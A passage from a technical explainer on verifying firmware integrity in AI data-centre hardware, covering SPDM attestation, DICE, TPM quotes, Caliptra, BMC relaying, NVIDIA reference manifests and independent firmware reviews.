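The section directs the department to draw on existing documents where feasible, including NIST's SP 800 series. SP 1800-34 is in a different series, so the law doesn't refer to it directly. The framework should also extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for checking contractors' security. In September, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that officials were reviewing contractors' comments before revising the scheme.

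The framework's strictest level seems most likely to include hardware checks. AGORA's text calls for protection similar to that of national security systems for the AI systems that the most capable attackers would want. The NSA already encourages acceptance testing with platform certificates for national security systems. However, the Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The law required a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but sets no deadline for the finished framework or the contract rules.

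## How does a device prove which firmware it loaded?

A device proves which firmware it loaded by signing a hash of that firmware together with a random number that the verifier has just chosen. It signs with a private key that stays inside the hardware. The verifier checks the signature against the device's certificate, then compares the hash with the manufacturer's reference manifest. The proof is unreliable if altered firmware can use the key or falsify the hash, so chip designers try to prevent both.

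### The SPDM exchange

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines the messages used to ask a device which firmware it loaded and to return the answer. The side that asks is called the requester, and the side that answers is called the responder. In a server, the requester is often the baseboard management controller (BMC), and the responder might be a network card.

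The requester opens by sending three messages in a fixed order. In the first, it asks which SPDM versions the device supports. In the second, it asks what the device can do, including whether it can sign its measurements. Some devices can only send unsigned measurements, which anyone on the connection could change. The requester uses the third message to agree with the device on a hash function and a signature algorithm that both support.

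An attacker on the connection might delete the stronger algorithms from that third message so that the two sides settle on a weak one. The device's later signature also covers these opening messages, so the requester would find that the message it sent differs from the one the device signed, unless the attacker could already forge signatures under the weaker algorithm.

Next, the requester fetches the device's certificate chain. A device has up to eight slots for chains, and the requester can first ask for a hash of each chain and skip downloading any it already has. The chain stops an attacker from passing off an invented key as the manufacturer's, but a counterfeit device can present a copy of a genuine chain.

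The challenge catches the counterfeit, which lacks the private key, just as with the Seagate drives in NIST's prototype. The requester sends a 32-byte random number, called a nonce, and the device replies with a signature:

*signature = Sign(private key, all messages so far, including the nonce)*

"All messages" means the opening negotiation, the certificate messages, the challenge and the device's reply, apart from the signature itself. The requester checks the signature against its own record of these messages. If someone changed a single bit in transit, in either direction, the requester's record differs from the one the device signed, and the check fails.

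The requester has now identified the device. The same reply can also include a combined hash of all the measurements, if the requester asks for it. This hash can show that a measurement changed, but not which one.

The verifier sends the device a measurement request, and the device returns numbered blocks, each holding a hash or a plain value. A block can describe the code in ROM, the changeable firmware, a hardware or firmware setting, or a version number. Without this request, a genuine device with altered firmware could pass on its identity alone.

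One kind of block reports whether a debug mode is active. DMTF advises against trusting a device in "invasive" debug mode, which can let someone read its keys or change its firmware. Another bit in the same block can record whether anyone has used that mode since the device left manufacturing. A verifier can use this block to reject a device with open debug access, even if its firmware hash is correct.

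DMTF leaves most block numbers for manufacturers to assign. Block 3 might be the main firmware on one card and a group of settings on another, so a verifier cannot interpret the blocks without the manufacturer's description.

The signature covers the opening negotiation, the measurement requests, a new nonce and the measurements, so nobody can change a measurement in transit unnoticed. Signing is slow on a small chip, so a requester can ask for several measurement blocks unsigned and then request one signature that covers them all. It should not act on any block until it has checked that signature. If it sends another kind of message partway through, the record of messages to be signed starts again and the final signature no longer covers the earlier blocks.

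*Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) found that SPDM's start-up messages took tens of milliseconds on a simple virtual device. A real chip may be slower, but a delay of this size would hardly matter in a server that takes minutes to start. The larger overheads in the study came from using SPDM to encrypt all traffic to a virtual hard drive, which attestation does not require.

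### Old replies and old measurements

If every measurement request were the same, an attacker could record a network card's signed reply while the card runs approved firmware, then install altered firmware and answer later requests with the recorded reply. The signature would still be valid.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply. Monday's signature covers Monday's nonce, so it fails when the verifier checks it against a record containing Tuesday's. A 32-byte nonce has 2^256 possible values. An attacker who had stored a trillion old replies, each to a different nonce, would have about one chance in 10^65 of having one that matches the new nonce.

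This works only if the attacker can't predict the number. If the verifier counted upwards, the attacker could send the card the next hundred numbers while it still had good firmware, save the responses, and replay them after changing the firmware.

A fresh signature can also cover an old measurement. SPDM lets a device return values computed at its last reset, and the device states in the opening messages whether it can measure itself again on request. If it can't, a new nonce shows that the device signed the reply just now, but the hash describes the firmware at start-up, perhaps weeks ago. Code that an attacker injected into the running device since then would not appear in the hash. DMTF says the operator has to reset the device to get a fresh value. On a busy cluster, that means interrupting a job.

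### A key that changes with the firmware

None of this helps if altered firmware holds the signing key, because it could sign the approved hash instead of its own. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method from the Trusted Computing Group, addresses this by making the key depend on the firmware.

Each chip contains a random number called the unique device secret (UDS). After a reset, only the DICE code can read it. That code hashes the next piece of code to run and mixes the hash with the secret to produce a value called the compound device identifier (CDI). It then blocks access to the secret, erases any traces of it from memory, and starts the code it hashed, passing it the CDI.

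Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two formulas. The simpler one is:

*CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(first measured code))*

The sign ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. The other formula uses HMAC, a keyed hash function, and protects the secret better. A manufacturer can choose either formula, because the CDI stays inside the device and nobody outside needs to recompute it.

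A real hash is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 10,007. The device secret is 57 and the original firmware is the number 1234. An attacker changes the firmware to 1235.

| Step | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 1234 | 1235 |
| H(firmware) | 1692 | 4161 |
| Secret joined to that hash | 571692 | 574161 |
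| CDI | 680 | 2746 |

The altered firmware receives 2746. To compute 680 it would need the secret, and DICE has already blocked access to that. An attacker could guess a secret as small as the one in this example, but a real one is too long to guess, and computing it from the CDI is infeasible.

The device then uses the CDI as the starting value for generating a key pair. Altered firmware gets a different key pair, so its public key does not match the one in the manufacturer's certificate.

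The Trusted Computing Group used to call the code in the formula the "first mutable code". It changed the name because some devices keep this code in ROM, where it can't be changed. On those devices the formula works the same way, but the check on changeable firmware has to come from the next stage.

Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes how phones handle those later stages. Each stage uses its own CDI in place of the device secret:

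*next CDI = KDF(current CDI, H(next image))*

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into another. Each stage also signs a certificate for the next stage that includes its measurement, a hash of its firmware. If an attacker alters a later stage, the certificates' signatures still verify, but one certificate contains the altered firmware's hash, and the verifier has to notice that this hash is wrong.

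SPDM supports chains of this kind. The manufacturer certifies a device key that stays the same whatever firmware the device runs. The device uses that key to sign "alias" certificates that can change at each restart, and the last alias key signs the challenge and the measurements.

A security patch changes the CDI just as an attack does. If the manufacturer patches the first measured code, the device gets a new identity and needs a new certificate. Putting that code in ROM avoids the problem, but the manufacturer can then never fix the code.

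DICE does not measure its own code. Some manufacturers make that code updatable, and the Trusted Computing Group states that updating it does not change the CDI, so customers have to trust the manufacturer's update process. If a bug in genuine firmware lets an attacker copy the CDI, the attacker can impersonate a device running that firmware, even after replacing it with other firmware.

### Inside the chip, beside it, or in a TPM

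The secret and the first code must be stored in a protected place. NVIDIA uses a root of trust inside or outside the device, depending on the product.

An internal root of trust is part of the same chip as the processors it checks. It can measure firmware as the chip loads it, and the measurement never crosses the circuit board, where someone with physical access could tamper with it. However, the manufacturer has to design the root of trust into the chip from the start, and fixing a flaw in the ROM usually requires a new chip.

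An external root of trust is a separate security chip on the board, typically placed where it can read a neighbouring component's firmware storage. A server maker can add one to protect a component that has no root of trust of its own, and can use the same model of chip with many different components. But the chip measures the firmware in storage and can't confirm that the component runs the same firmware. An attacker who could tamper with the wiring between the chip and the component might send good firmware to the chip and different firmware to the component.

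The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) extends its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs) with measurements that code on the host sends it. It doesn't read the firmware itself.

A register starts at a known value, usually zero. After the host has reported measurements *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃*, it contains:

*PCR = H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃)*

Changing any measurement, or the order of the measurements, changes the final value. The register holds only this value, so the host also keeps a log of the individual measurements. Malware can edit the log, which is an ordinary file or table in memory, so the verifier recalculates the final value from the log and compares it with the register.

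The verifier gets the register's value in a signed report called a quote:

*quote = Sign(TPM key, nonce, hash of the chosen PCRs)*

The nonce serves the same purpose here as in SPDM. According to *DICE Security Guide*, an online tutorial, DICE attests through a chain of certificates from the start-up stages, whereas a TPM attests through a quote over its registers. SPDM can carry either style, since a device may report a running hash built the same way as a PCR.

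The TPM keeps its key away from the host's firmware, so altered firmware cannot sign a false quote. But the first code to run could still send the TPM a false measurement, so server makers often add an internal or external root of trust to check that code.

### Caliptra

Most internal roots of trust are closed designs, so customers have to rely on what each chip maker says about its own. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA announced an open alternative called Caliptra in 2022. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a block that a company builds into its own chip, such as a CPU, GPU or drive controller. The project publishes the specification, the hardware design and the firmware. Anyone may use them or contribute to them, but the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

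Caliptra's founders wanted to move away from security chips separate from the processor, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). They also wanted one design in place of many. A researcher who finds a flaw in Caliptra helps every company that uses it, but the same flaw would affect all their chips at once.

The first version of Caliptra handled identity and measurement. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post for Microsoft, describes additions that include recovery from damaged firmware, key management for encrypted drives, and signature algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The full design takes 1,640,145 logic gates, a small area on a data-centre processor with tens of billions of transistors. About 62% of the gates are for cryptography and for storing and moving keys.

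Outside firms formally verify the design, which means checking mathematically that it has certain properties, and the project publishes its tests and results. This is better evidence than a manufacturer's private assurance, but it covers only the published design. A chip maker can still connect the block wrongly or add a debug route around it, and a buyer can't confirm from the source code that the chip matches the published design.

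It is harder to establish which data-centre chips contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no chip. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written around the 2022 launch, identifies no product on sale either. It forecast, based on conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require the block in every processor, networking chip and memory or storage controller they buy. A company's role as a founder does not show that its current chips include Caliptra. Operators who want it should ask the supplier which version a particular chip contains and how to obtain evidence signed by Caliptra.

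### Reports relayed by an untrusted BMC

The verifier usually runs on another machine and can't reach a network card's security hardware directly, so it goes through the BMC, which communicates with the devices over the board's management connections. These connections use the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), a common packet format that works over USB, PCIe and simple two-wire buses such as I2C. Each MCTP message has a type number, and SPDM's is 5, according to Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019). The BMC can therefore send SPDM requests over the same wires it uses for ordinary inventory queries.

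A remote check takes five steps:

1. The verifier picks a nonce and sends it to the BMC, normally through Redfish.
2. The BMC puts the nonce in an SPDM measurement request and sends it to the device over MCTP.
3. The device signs the exchange, including the nonce and its measurements.
4. The BMC returns the messages, the signature and the certificate chain.
5. The verifier checks the chain against its own copy of the manufacturer's root certificate, then checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements.

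An attacker who controls the BMC can read the report, but the last step exposes any changed measurement or reused reply because the attacker does not have the device's private key. The BMC is also the requester, so a compromised BMC could ask the device for a weak algorithm. If the signed record includes the negotiation, as in SPDM 1.4, the verifier can see that choice and refuse the report.

A signature can't stop an attacker from blocking the request, delaying it or claiming that the device is broken. The operator therefore has to set a time limit for replies and treat a missing report as a failed check. Otherwise, the attacker could avoid detection by not replying.

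A compromised BMC could also forward the request to a different device of the same model that runs approved firmware. The reply would have a valid signature, the right nonce and the right hash. To catch this, the verifier needs an inventory of which certificate belongs in which slot, and the BMC must not be able to edit it.

The protection disappears if the verifier relies on the BMC's verdict instead of checking the signed messages. Reading a device's integrity status through Redfish is convenient, but a compromised BMC can falsify that status like any other Redfish entry.

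The open-source BMC software OpenBMC was still gaining these functions in 2026. In *SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing*, Beihl (2026) reported running a full OpenBMC image on an emulated BMC chip. The software found a simulated device over MCTP, fetched its certificates, challenged it and published the result through Redfish. The tests included a device with the wrong key, which the software rejected, and devices that did not answer. In a follow-up, Beihl said that six more patches took the suite from passing none of 13 tests to passing all 17. Two of the new tests covered signed measurements on demand, the function a remote verifier needs. The results show that the software can work end to end, but they do not yet show how it performs with real devices and busy management buses.

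Ratan (2026), replying to Beihl, pointed out that the challenge was optional in SPDM 1.1. Software that asks for signed measurements can skip the challenge and still confirm that the device holds its private key.

Linux developers have been working on a similar route through the host. Proposed code, discussed in a February 2026 message on the Linux kernel mailing list, would pass a device's certificate chain and the full SPDM record to ordinary programs. A program could then forward them to an outside verifier, which would not have to trust the kernel's check of the device.

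Encryption would hide the reports from the BMC, but the verifier can detect changes without it. SPDM offers encrypted sessions, and NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM* (2025) states that the company can make them available for its networking devices on request.

### Current and deployed versions

The newest generation of the standard is SPDM 1.4, which DMTF published in May 2025. A minor correction seems to have followed, since an August 2026 copy of DMTF's description of its reference software lists version 1.4.1. The international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, released in February 2026, adopts the older SPDM 1.3.1, according to DMTF (2026).

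Deployed hardware is further behind. NVIDIA lists SPDM 1.1 for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink6 switch chip. Version 1.1 first appeared in August 2020, so some of the newest networking hardware for AI clusters uses a six-year-old version of the protocol.

Older versions of the protocol can still be used to check firmware. DMTF's reference software lists every message in the exchange described above under version 1.0, and DMTF was still issuing corrections to version 1.1 in September 2024. Later versions change some fields and signing rules, so a verifier has to apply the rules of the version the device negotiated.

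A device limited to SPDM 1.1 mainly loses long-term protection, because it signs with older algorithms that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. In 2025, DMTF and its partners announced support for signatures that resist quantum computers (DMTF, 2025). To use these signatures, the device would need a firmware update or, if its chip can't support them, new hardware.

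## Where do known-good reference values come from?

The best source is usually the device's manufacturer, which can publish a signed file of expected measurements, called a reference manifest, with each firmware release. If the manufacturer doesn't publish one, the operator can hash firmware it has downloaded, pay for access to another company's database, or record measurements from its own machines. The operator also needs its own list of allowed versions, because a manifest can stay valid long after researchers find flaws in the firmware it describes.

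### The manufacturer's manifest

NVIDIA generates its GPU manifests while building each driver and VBIOS, according to its *Introduction* to the service that distributes them. At that point it has the exact code and knows which parts the device will measure, so it can calculate the right hashes.

An operator who relies on a manifest trusts the manufacturer's build computers and signing keys. If an attacker added malicious code before the build, the manufacturer would sign a manifest that matched the malicious firmware. Ordinary mistakes are more likely than attacks. If a manifest is late, missing or incorrect, a healthy device fails the check, and staff who see many such failures may start to override them.

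NVIDIA uses two manifest formats. Its GPU manifests are XML files that follow a Trusted Computing Group format. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives an example for a Blackwell GPU, with a numbered list of SHA-384 hashes, NVIDIA's signature and the certificates needed to check it. For network devices, NVIDIA uses the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a compact binary format. An operator with both kinds of device therefore needs software that reads both formats.

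Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, designed CoRIM for products with several suppliers. The company that makes a chip can supply the values for that chip, while the server maker supplies those for the board. A CoRIM file has an identifier, a signature and one or more sections, each of which describes a hardware or firmware module. A section contains statements with a subject and a set of values, such as:

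*(ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082) should have (these five measurements)*

The verifier first records what the device reported and signed. It then looks for a matching statement in the manifest. If it finds one, it marks the device's claim as confirmed by the manufacturer. Otherwise the claim stays in the record, supported only by the device's own report, and the operator's policy determines what happens next.

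CoRIM is not yet a finished standard. Draft 12 came out on 1 November 2026 and is in "last call", the final round of comments within the working group that wrote it. Fioccola (2026) reviewed an earlier draft in January, in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09*, and wanted its minor problems resolved before publication.

NVIDIA's network manifests follow draft 06 of the CoRIM standard, according to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, and the company warns that this may change once the standard is final. Draft 07 dropped two markers that NVIDIA's files still had in April 2025, when a contributor to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki examined one. The contributor had to remove the markers before an open-source CoRIM tool could read the file.

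### NVIDIA's public manifest service

NVIDIA opened its manifest service for general use in August 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. A verifier can request a list of all manifest identifiers or fetch one manifest by its identifier. NVIDIA does not require a login to fetch a manifest.

The identifiers show which product and version each manifest covers. The examples below come from the IETF wiki. They mostly follow the patterns in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, but the documented VBIOS pattern has three fields and the real identifier has four.

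| Component | Example identifier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` | GH100 chip, driver version 535.104.05 |
| GPU VBIOS | `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001` | Board and product variant, then apparently VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01 |
| Network card | `NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA` | ConnectX-7, firmware 28.39.4082, card model MCX713104AC-ADA |
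| NVSwitch | `NV_SWITCH_BIOS_5612_0002_890_96105E0001` | Board, product variant and chip, then apparently the firmware version |

A GPU needs two manifests, one for the VBIOS on the board and one for the firmware that comes with the driver. A network card needs a manifest that matches both its exact model and its firmware version.

In April 2025, the ConnectX-7 was the only product on the service with a CoRIM manifest. NVIDIA has since added manifests for the ConnectX-8, the ConnectX-9 and the BlueField-3 DPU. It also publishes the ConnectX manifests alongside the firmware downloads.

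NVIDIA says running the service outside the customer's infrastructure is an advantage because an intruder in the customer's network can't reach the files. The signature already prevents an intruder from changing a stored manifest, but a separate service also makes it harder to delete a new manifest or restore an old one whose signature is still valid.

Using the service reduces an operator's privacy because NVIDIA collects IP addresses and, for GPU attestation, certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. An operator can reveal less by downloading the manifests in bulk and checking devices itself, but it then has to keep its copies up to date.

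### Checking a ConnectX-7 network card

The manifest for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082, decoded on the IETF wiki, contains five expected measurements. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains that the first is a version number and the other four are SHA-512 hashes of successive boot stages. The version number, 1.0.0, identifies the layout of the measurements, so that NVIDIA can change the layout later without verifiers misreading them. The firmware version appears separately, in the manifest's identifier.

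Suppose an operator has approved only version 28.39.4082 and checks three cards of the same model. Card A runs that version unchanged. Someone has altered the third boot stage on card B. Card C runs another genuine NVIDIA release. The expected values below are the first eight digits of the values in NVIDIA's manifest, and the mismatched values (in bold) are invented.

| Measurement | Expected | Card A | Card B | Card C |
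|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: layout version | 00000001 | 00000001 | 00000001 | 00000001 |
| 2: boot stage 1 | f8f6ea6f… | f8f6ea6f… | f8f6ea6f… | **3ea91c50…** |
| 3: boot stage 2 | 0598af8e… | 0598af8e… | 0598af8e… | **b7720d1f…** |
| 4: boot stage 3 | 52cf172e… | 52cf172e… | **9d03b7e4…** | **10c8e59a…** |
| 5: boot stage 4 | 6ac2edc7… | 6ac2edc7… | 6ac2edc7… | **c54f3d82…** |

All five values from card A match, so it passes.

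Card B fails on measurement 4, which covers boot stage 3 because measurement 1 is the layout version. The verifier searches NVIDIA's other manifests for this card model and doesn't find the hash in any of them. The cause could be an attack, corrupted storage, or a special build from NVIDIA's support staff that never had a public manifest. The operator should take the card out of service until it knows the cause. It should also be wary of the matching fourth stage, because if each stage measures the next, the altered third stage could have supplied a false hash for the fourth.

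Card C fails on all four hashes, but every hash matches when the verifier fetches the manifest for the version the card reports. The verifier doesn't have to trust the reported version for this step, since a false version number would lead it to a manifest with the wrong hashes. Card C therefore has genuine firmware that the operator hasn't approved. Perhaps a technician installed a replacement card with its factory version, or an attacker rolled the card back to a release with a known flaw. The operator needs to check the maintenance records, then install the approved version.

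A verifier that accepted anything NVIDIA had signed would have passed card C. A verifier that checked only against the approved hashes would have rejected cards B and C without distinguishing possible tampering from a missed update.

### When there is no manifest

The operator might instead download the firmware file from the manufacturer, check its signature and compute its hash. This means trusting the manufacturer's signing key and the operator's own download computer.

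The hash often can't be compared with what the device reports, because a download may hold several pieces of firmware and packaging, while the device measures only certain parts. Hashing a whole ConnectX-7 download would give one value, which would match none of the four the card reports. The method works better where the operator can copy the complete firmware out of a device and compare it with the manufacturer's file, as government agencies advised owners of Cisco routers to do after the BlackTech attacks. To get values in the device's own format, the operator can install the downloaded firmware on a test device it has reason to trust and record its measurements.

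A third-party database saves the work of gathering reference values by collecting them for many manufacturers' products. Eclypsium advertises 15 million entries, which it describes both as "known good firmware images" and as "cryptographic firmware hashes". These aren't the same, because one image can produce several hashes. The company also gives no breakdown by product, so the total doesn't show how well the database covers GPUs or the network cards in AI servers.

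The operator has to trust the database company to collect genuine firmware and hash it correctly. If the company mistakes a malicious image for a good one, every customer's check will accept it. A newly released version may be missing from the database for a while and cause false alarms. But a company that gathers firmware from many customers could notice an image that exists at only one site, which an operator checking only its own machines could not.

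### A baseline from the operator's own machines

With a baseline, the operator measures a machine once and treats the result as correct from then on. NICo, NVIDIA's software for managing servers that customers rent one after another, does this for the host's start-up process. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* calls the approach "trust on first use" and says it assumes the machine is uncompromised when NICo first measures it.

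NICo reads the registers of the server's TPM when the server first joins and again after each customer returns it. It groups servers by vendor, product and BIOS version, and stores one or more sets of accepted values for each group. A server whose values match none of them doesn't get the certificates it needs to communicate with the management system. It retries every minute, for up to ten years, until an administrator approves its values or fixes the problem.

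If the first server measured already has altered firmware, an administrator who approves its values makes the implant part of the baseline. That server and any others in the group with the same implant then pass every later check. Clean servers fail, including the first server once someone has repaired it.

Measuring a whole group of servers before approving any of them reduces this risk. If 199 of 200 identical servers report one value and the last reports another, the operator should inspect that server. The comparison doesn't help if someone altered all 200 in the same way before delivery, because their values would all match. The operator then needs a reference value from outside the group, such as the manufacturer's.

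A baseline can also preserve bad settings. NVIDIA's documentation includes the start-up record of a Dell server with Secure Boot and protection against direct memory access turned off. If an administrator included the register for these settings in the baseline, the server would pass verification without those protections, and turning them on would make it fail.

Administrators can weaken the check further to save time by setting NICo to approve every server's values automatically. NVIDIA cautions that a site run this way isn't enforcing any particular values, but administrators may be tempted because TPM values can change often. NVIDIA recommends the TPM check for stable environments and advises operators to study past reports before choosing which registers to include. It also says the check isn't suited to detecting changes in firmware other than the host's UEFI, so it can't replace manifests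 for GPUs and network cards.

NSA's *CoRIM* describes a tool that creates reference manifests, which operators can use to record their own values in a standard format. Signing a manifest protects those values from later changes but does not correct any that were wrong at the start.

### Expiry, revocation and the approved list

A manifest signed in 2025 will still match the same firmware in 2035, even if researchers have found flaws in that firmware by then. An expiry date would limit this risk. CoRIM has an optional field for one, but the ConnectX-7 manifest on the IETF wiki omits it. The certificate for the key that signed the manifest is valid until the end of 2039. With short expiry dates, however, healthy cards would start failing verification the day a manifest expired if the manufacturer was slow to renew it.

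Revocation lets a manufacturer withdraw its approval early. NVIDIA's signing certificate includes addresses where a verifier can check whether NVIDIA has revoked it. Revoking the certificate would be the right response to a stolen signing key, but it would invalidate every manifest signed with that key, so it is a poor way to retire a single firmware version.

CoRIM has more precise tools. A manufacturer can publish a list of the manifest sections that verifiers should treat as active, and leave out those for unsafe versions. It can also issue a section that replaces an earlier one, though Birkholz and colleagues intend this for correcting errors. A third option is to set a minimum security version. The manufacturer raises a device's security version number when it fixes a serious flaw, and the verifier applies a simple rule:

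*accept only if reported security version ≥ minimum*

If the minimum version is 4, a card running version 3 fails even though its firmware is genuine, and a card running version 5 passes. The rule doesn't need a new entry for every release.

None of these replaces the operator's own list, because a manufacturer may keep an old firmware version available for customers who still depend on it. Each entry should give the device model, the server type, the firmware version and its hashes, and a date by which the operator will review or remove it.

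The list of known-good values has to allow for updates in progress. During a two-week upgrade, for example, both the old and new versions of a card's firmware are legitimate. The operator can approve both for those two weeks, then remove the old one from the list. If the operator forgets, an attacker can keep using the old version without failing a check.

Some firmware versions are also released together. In NVIDIA's switch trays, every BMC update package includes FPGA firmware, and the package's manifest covers both. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells operators to update the two together, unless the old and new packages contain the same FPGA firmware. An approved list that treated the two separately could accept a combination that NVIDIA never released.

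### Settings that differ between devices

Firmware hashes are easy to publish because every card with the same version has the same code. Settings, however, can differ from card to card for good reasons, and even a harmless difference changes the hash of the settings. Twenty independent on/off settings have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations, each with its own hash. If the hash also covers a serial number, every device has a different hash.

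The BlueField-3 reports 11 measurements, but NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* includes only five in the manifest: the layout version, three firmware hashes and the device's model identifiers. The other six are hashes of settings specific to each card. Two of these cover rollback counters, which record the oldest firmware version the card will accept. Healthy cards with different update histories can have different counters, and therefore different hashes.

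An operator can do more with a plain value than with a hash. The ConnectX-8 reports its minimum security versions as ordinary numbers, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*. The manifest doesn't give expected values for these either, but an operator can require them to be at least a chosen value. The card also reports whether anyone has applied a debug token, a file that unlocks special functions, since the card's last reset. The manifest does give an expected value for this report, with every debug flag clear, so a card that someone has unlocked for troubleshooting fails the comparison.

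NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* likewise covers only the start-up values that stay the same across machines and configurations. For switch trays, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. This avoids false alarms, but a verifier that follows the advice won't notice if someone weakens a setting outside the manifest. The operator can detect such changes by keeping a baseline for each device. For a BlueField-3, the operator saves a hash of the card's settings after configuring it, then investigates any change to the hash that no maintenance record explains.

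### Rebuilding firmware and logging releases

A manifest shows what firmware the manufacturer released, but a customer can't tell from it whether that firmware was built from the intended source code. Reproducible builds let anyone with the source check this, because compiling the same source with the same tools produces bit-for-bit identical files. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. If an attacker had altered the firmware by compromising the manufacturer's build computer, an independent rebuild would have a different hash from the released version. A rebuild would not reveal malicious code or mistakes in the source itself.

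The method depends on access to the source code. NVIDIA keeps most of its GPU firmware closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it. OpenBMC and Caliptra publish their source, which makes independent rebuilding possible in principle. But a server maker may ship a modified version of OpenBMC, and customers would need that version's source to check it.

A public firmware log protects against a different attack, in which someone steals a manufacturer's signing key, or forces the manufacturer to cooperate, and signs a special version for a single target. If devices or verifiers reject any firmware that isn't in the log, the attacker has to publish that version's hash there, where the manufacturer and outside researchers can notice it.

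The log's operator must not be able to delete entries quietly or show different lists to different people. The operator therefore hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left, which it signs. Changing any entry changes this final value. To prove that the log includes a particular entry, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, which is about log₂(*n*) hashes for *n* entries, or about 20 for a million.

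Apple keeps a log of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process AI requests from its phones and computers. NVIDIA's manifest service offers some of the same benefits because anyone can list its manifests. But the two functions described on the IETF wiki only list and fetch manifests, and neither proves to customers that they are all seeing the same complete list. Logs and reproducible builds therefore both appear to cover little of the hardware in most AI clusters.

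### Independent reviews under S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project started its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme in 2023 to have independent companies examine firmware for flaws. The project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists increasing the number of devices under continuous review as one of its aims. Microsoft describes these reviews as a complement to attestation. The signed measurement identifies the firmware on a device, and the review shows that specialists have examined that firmware.

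A review starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that the review can then have up to three levels. The first looks for vulnerabilities in a component, the second for weaknesses in how components interact, and the third for ways to attack the hardware physically. In one recent third-level review, the team tried to disturb a device's main chip so that it would skip its secure-boot checks, and quickly found that such attacks were plausible.

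The maker can fix problems found in the review and ask for a retest. It also decides whether to publish the short report, so a missing report could mean nobody reviewed the product or the maker kept the result private. Each report covers one firmware version on one product, and a new release needs a further review of what changed.

Kondziela and colleagues say the report gives assurance only that a review took place using a common method. It gives no pass or fail result and can list unresolved flaws, so buyers should read the findings and check which of the three levels the review covered.

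The known reviews cover some important firmware, but far from all the firmware in an AI server. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's start-up and runtime firmware in 2023. In 2024 AMI completed reviews of the community editions of its UEFI and BMC firmware, and AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) announced another for its newer open-source BMC software. AMI calls the result a certification, although the review has no pass mark. A server maker's own version may differ from the community editions reviewed. According to Microsoft, AMD was among the first companies to prototype a public short report for a GPU, the MI300X.

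In *Key Takeaways from the 2026 OCP APAC Summit* (2026), IOActive reports growing interest from device makers in these reviews, which it sells, but gives no figures for how many products have had one.

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for reviewers to check devices against. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes the testing company Keysight's review service, lists rollback protection as mandatory. Devices must also report firmware measurements through SPDM 1.5 or later, but NVIDIA lists SPDM 1.1 for its current network cards.

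## How are GPUs checked?

An NVIDIA data-centre GPU can sign a report of the firmware it loaded. A verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's VBIOS and driver manifests. The driver itself runs on the host's processors and isn't in the report, so the operator has to check it separately.

NVIDIA developed these checks for confidential computing. In this mode, the hardware isolates a customer's work and encrypts data leaving the protected area, so even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which the main processor protects with a feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. On newer GPUs, the firmware check also works without confidential computing.

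### How an H100 starts

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied the H100 on a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight GPUs. They gave a confidential virtual machine only one GPU, because their system didn't support several at once. They added recording code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and intercepted calls made by the closed parts.

On boards with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip starts first and checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The FSP's own ROM also checks this firmware, so an attacker would have to get altered code past both checks. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, starts next, followed by SEC2, which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing.

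The FSP copies the first piece of the GSP's firmware out of the host's memory before checking its signature. If it checked the signature first, an attacker on the host could swap the firmware in that memory before the FSP copied it.

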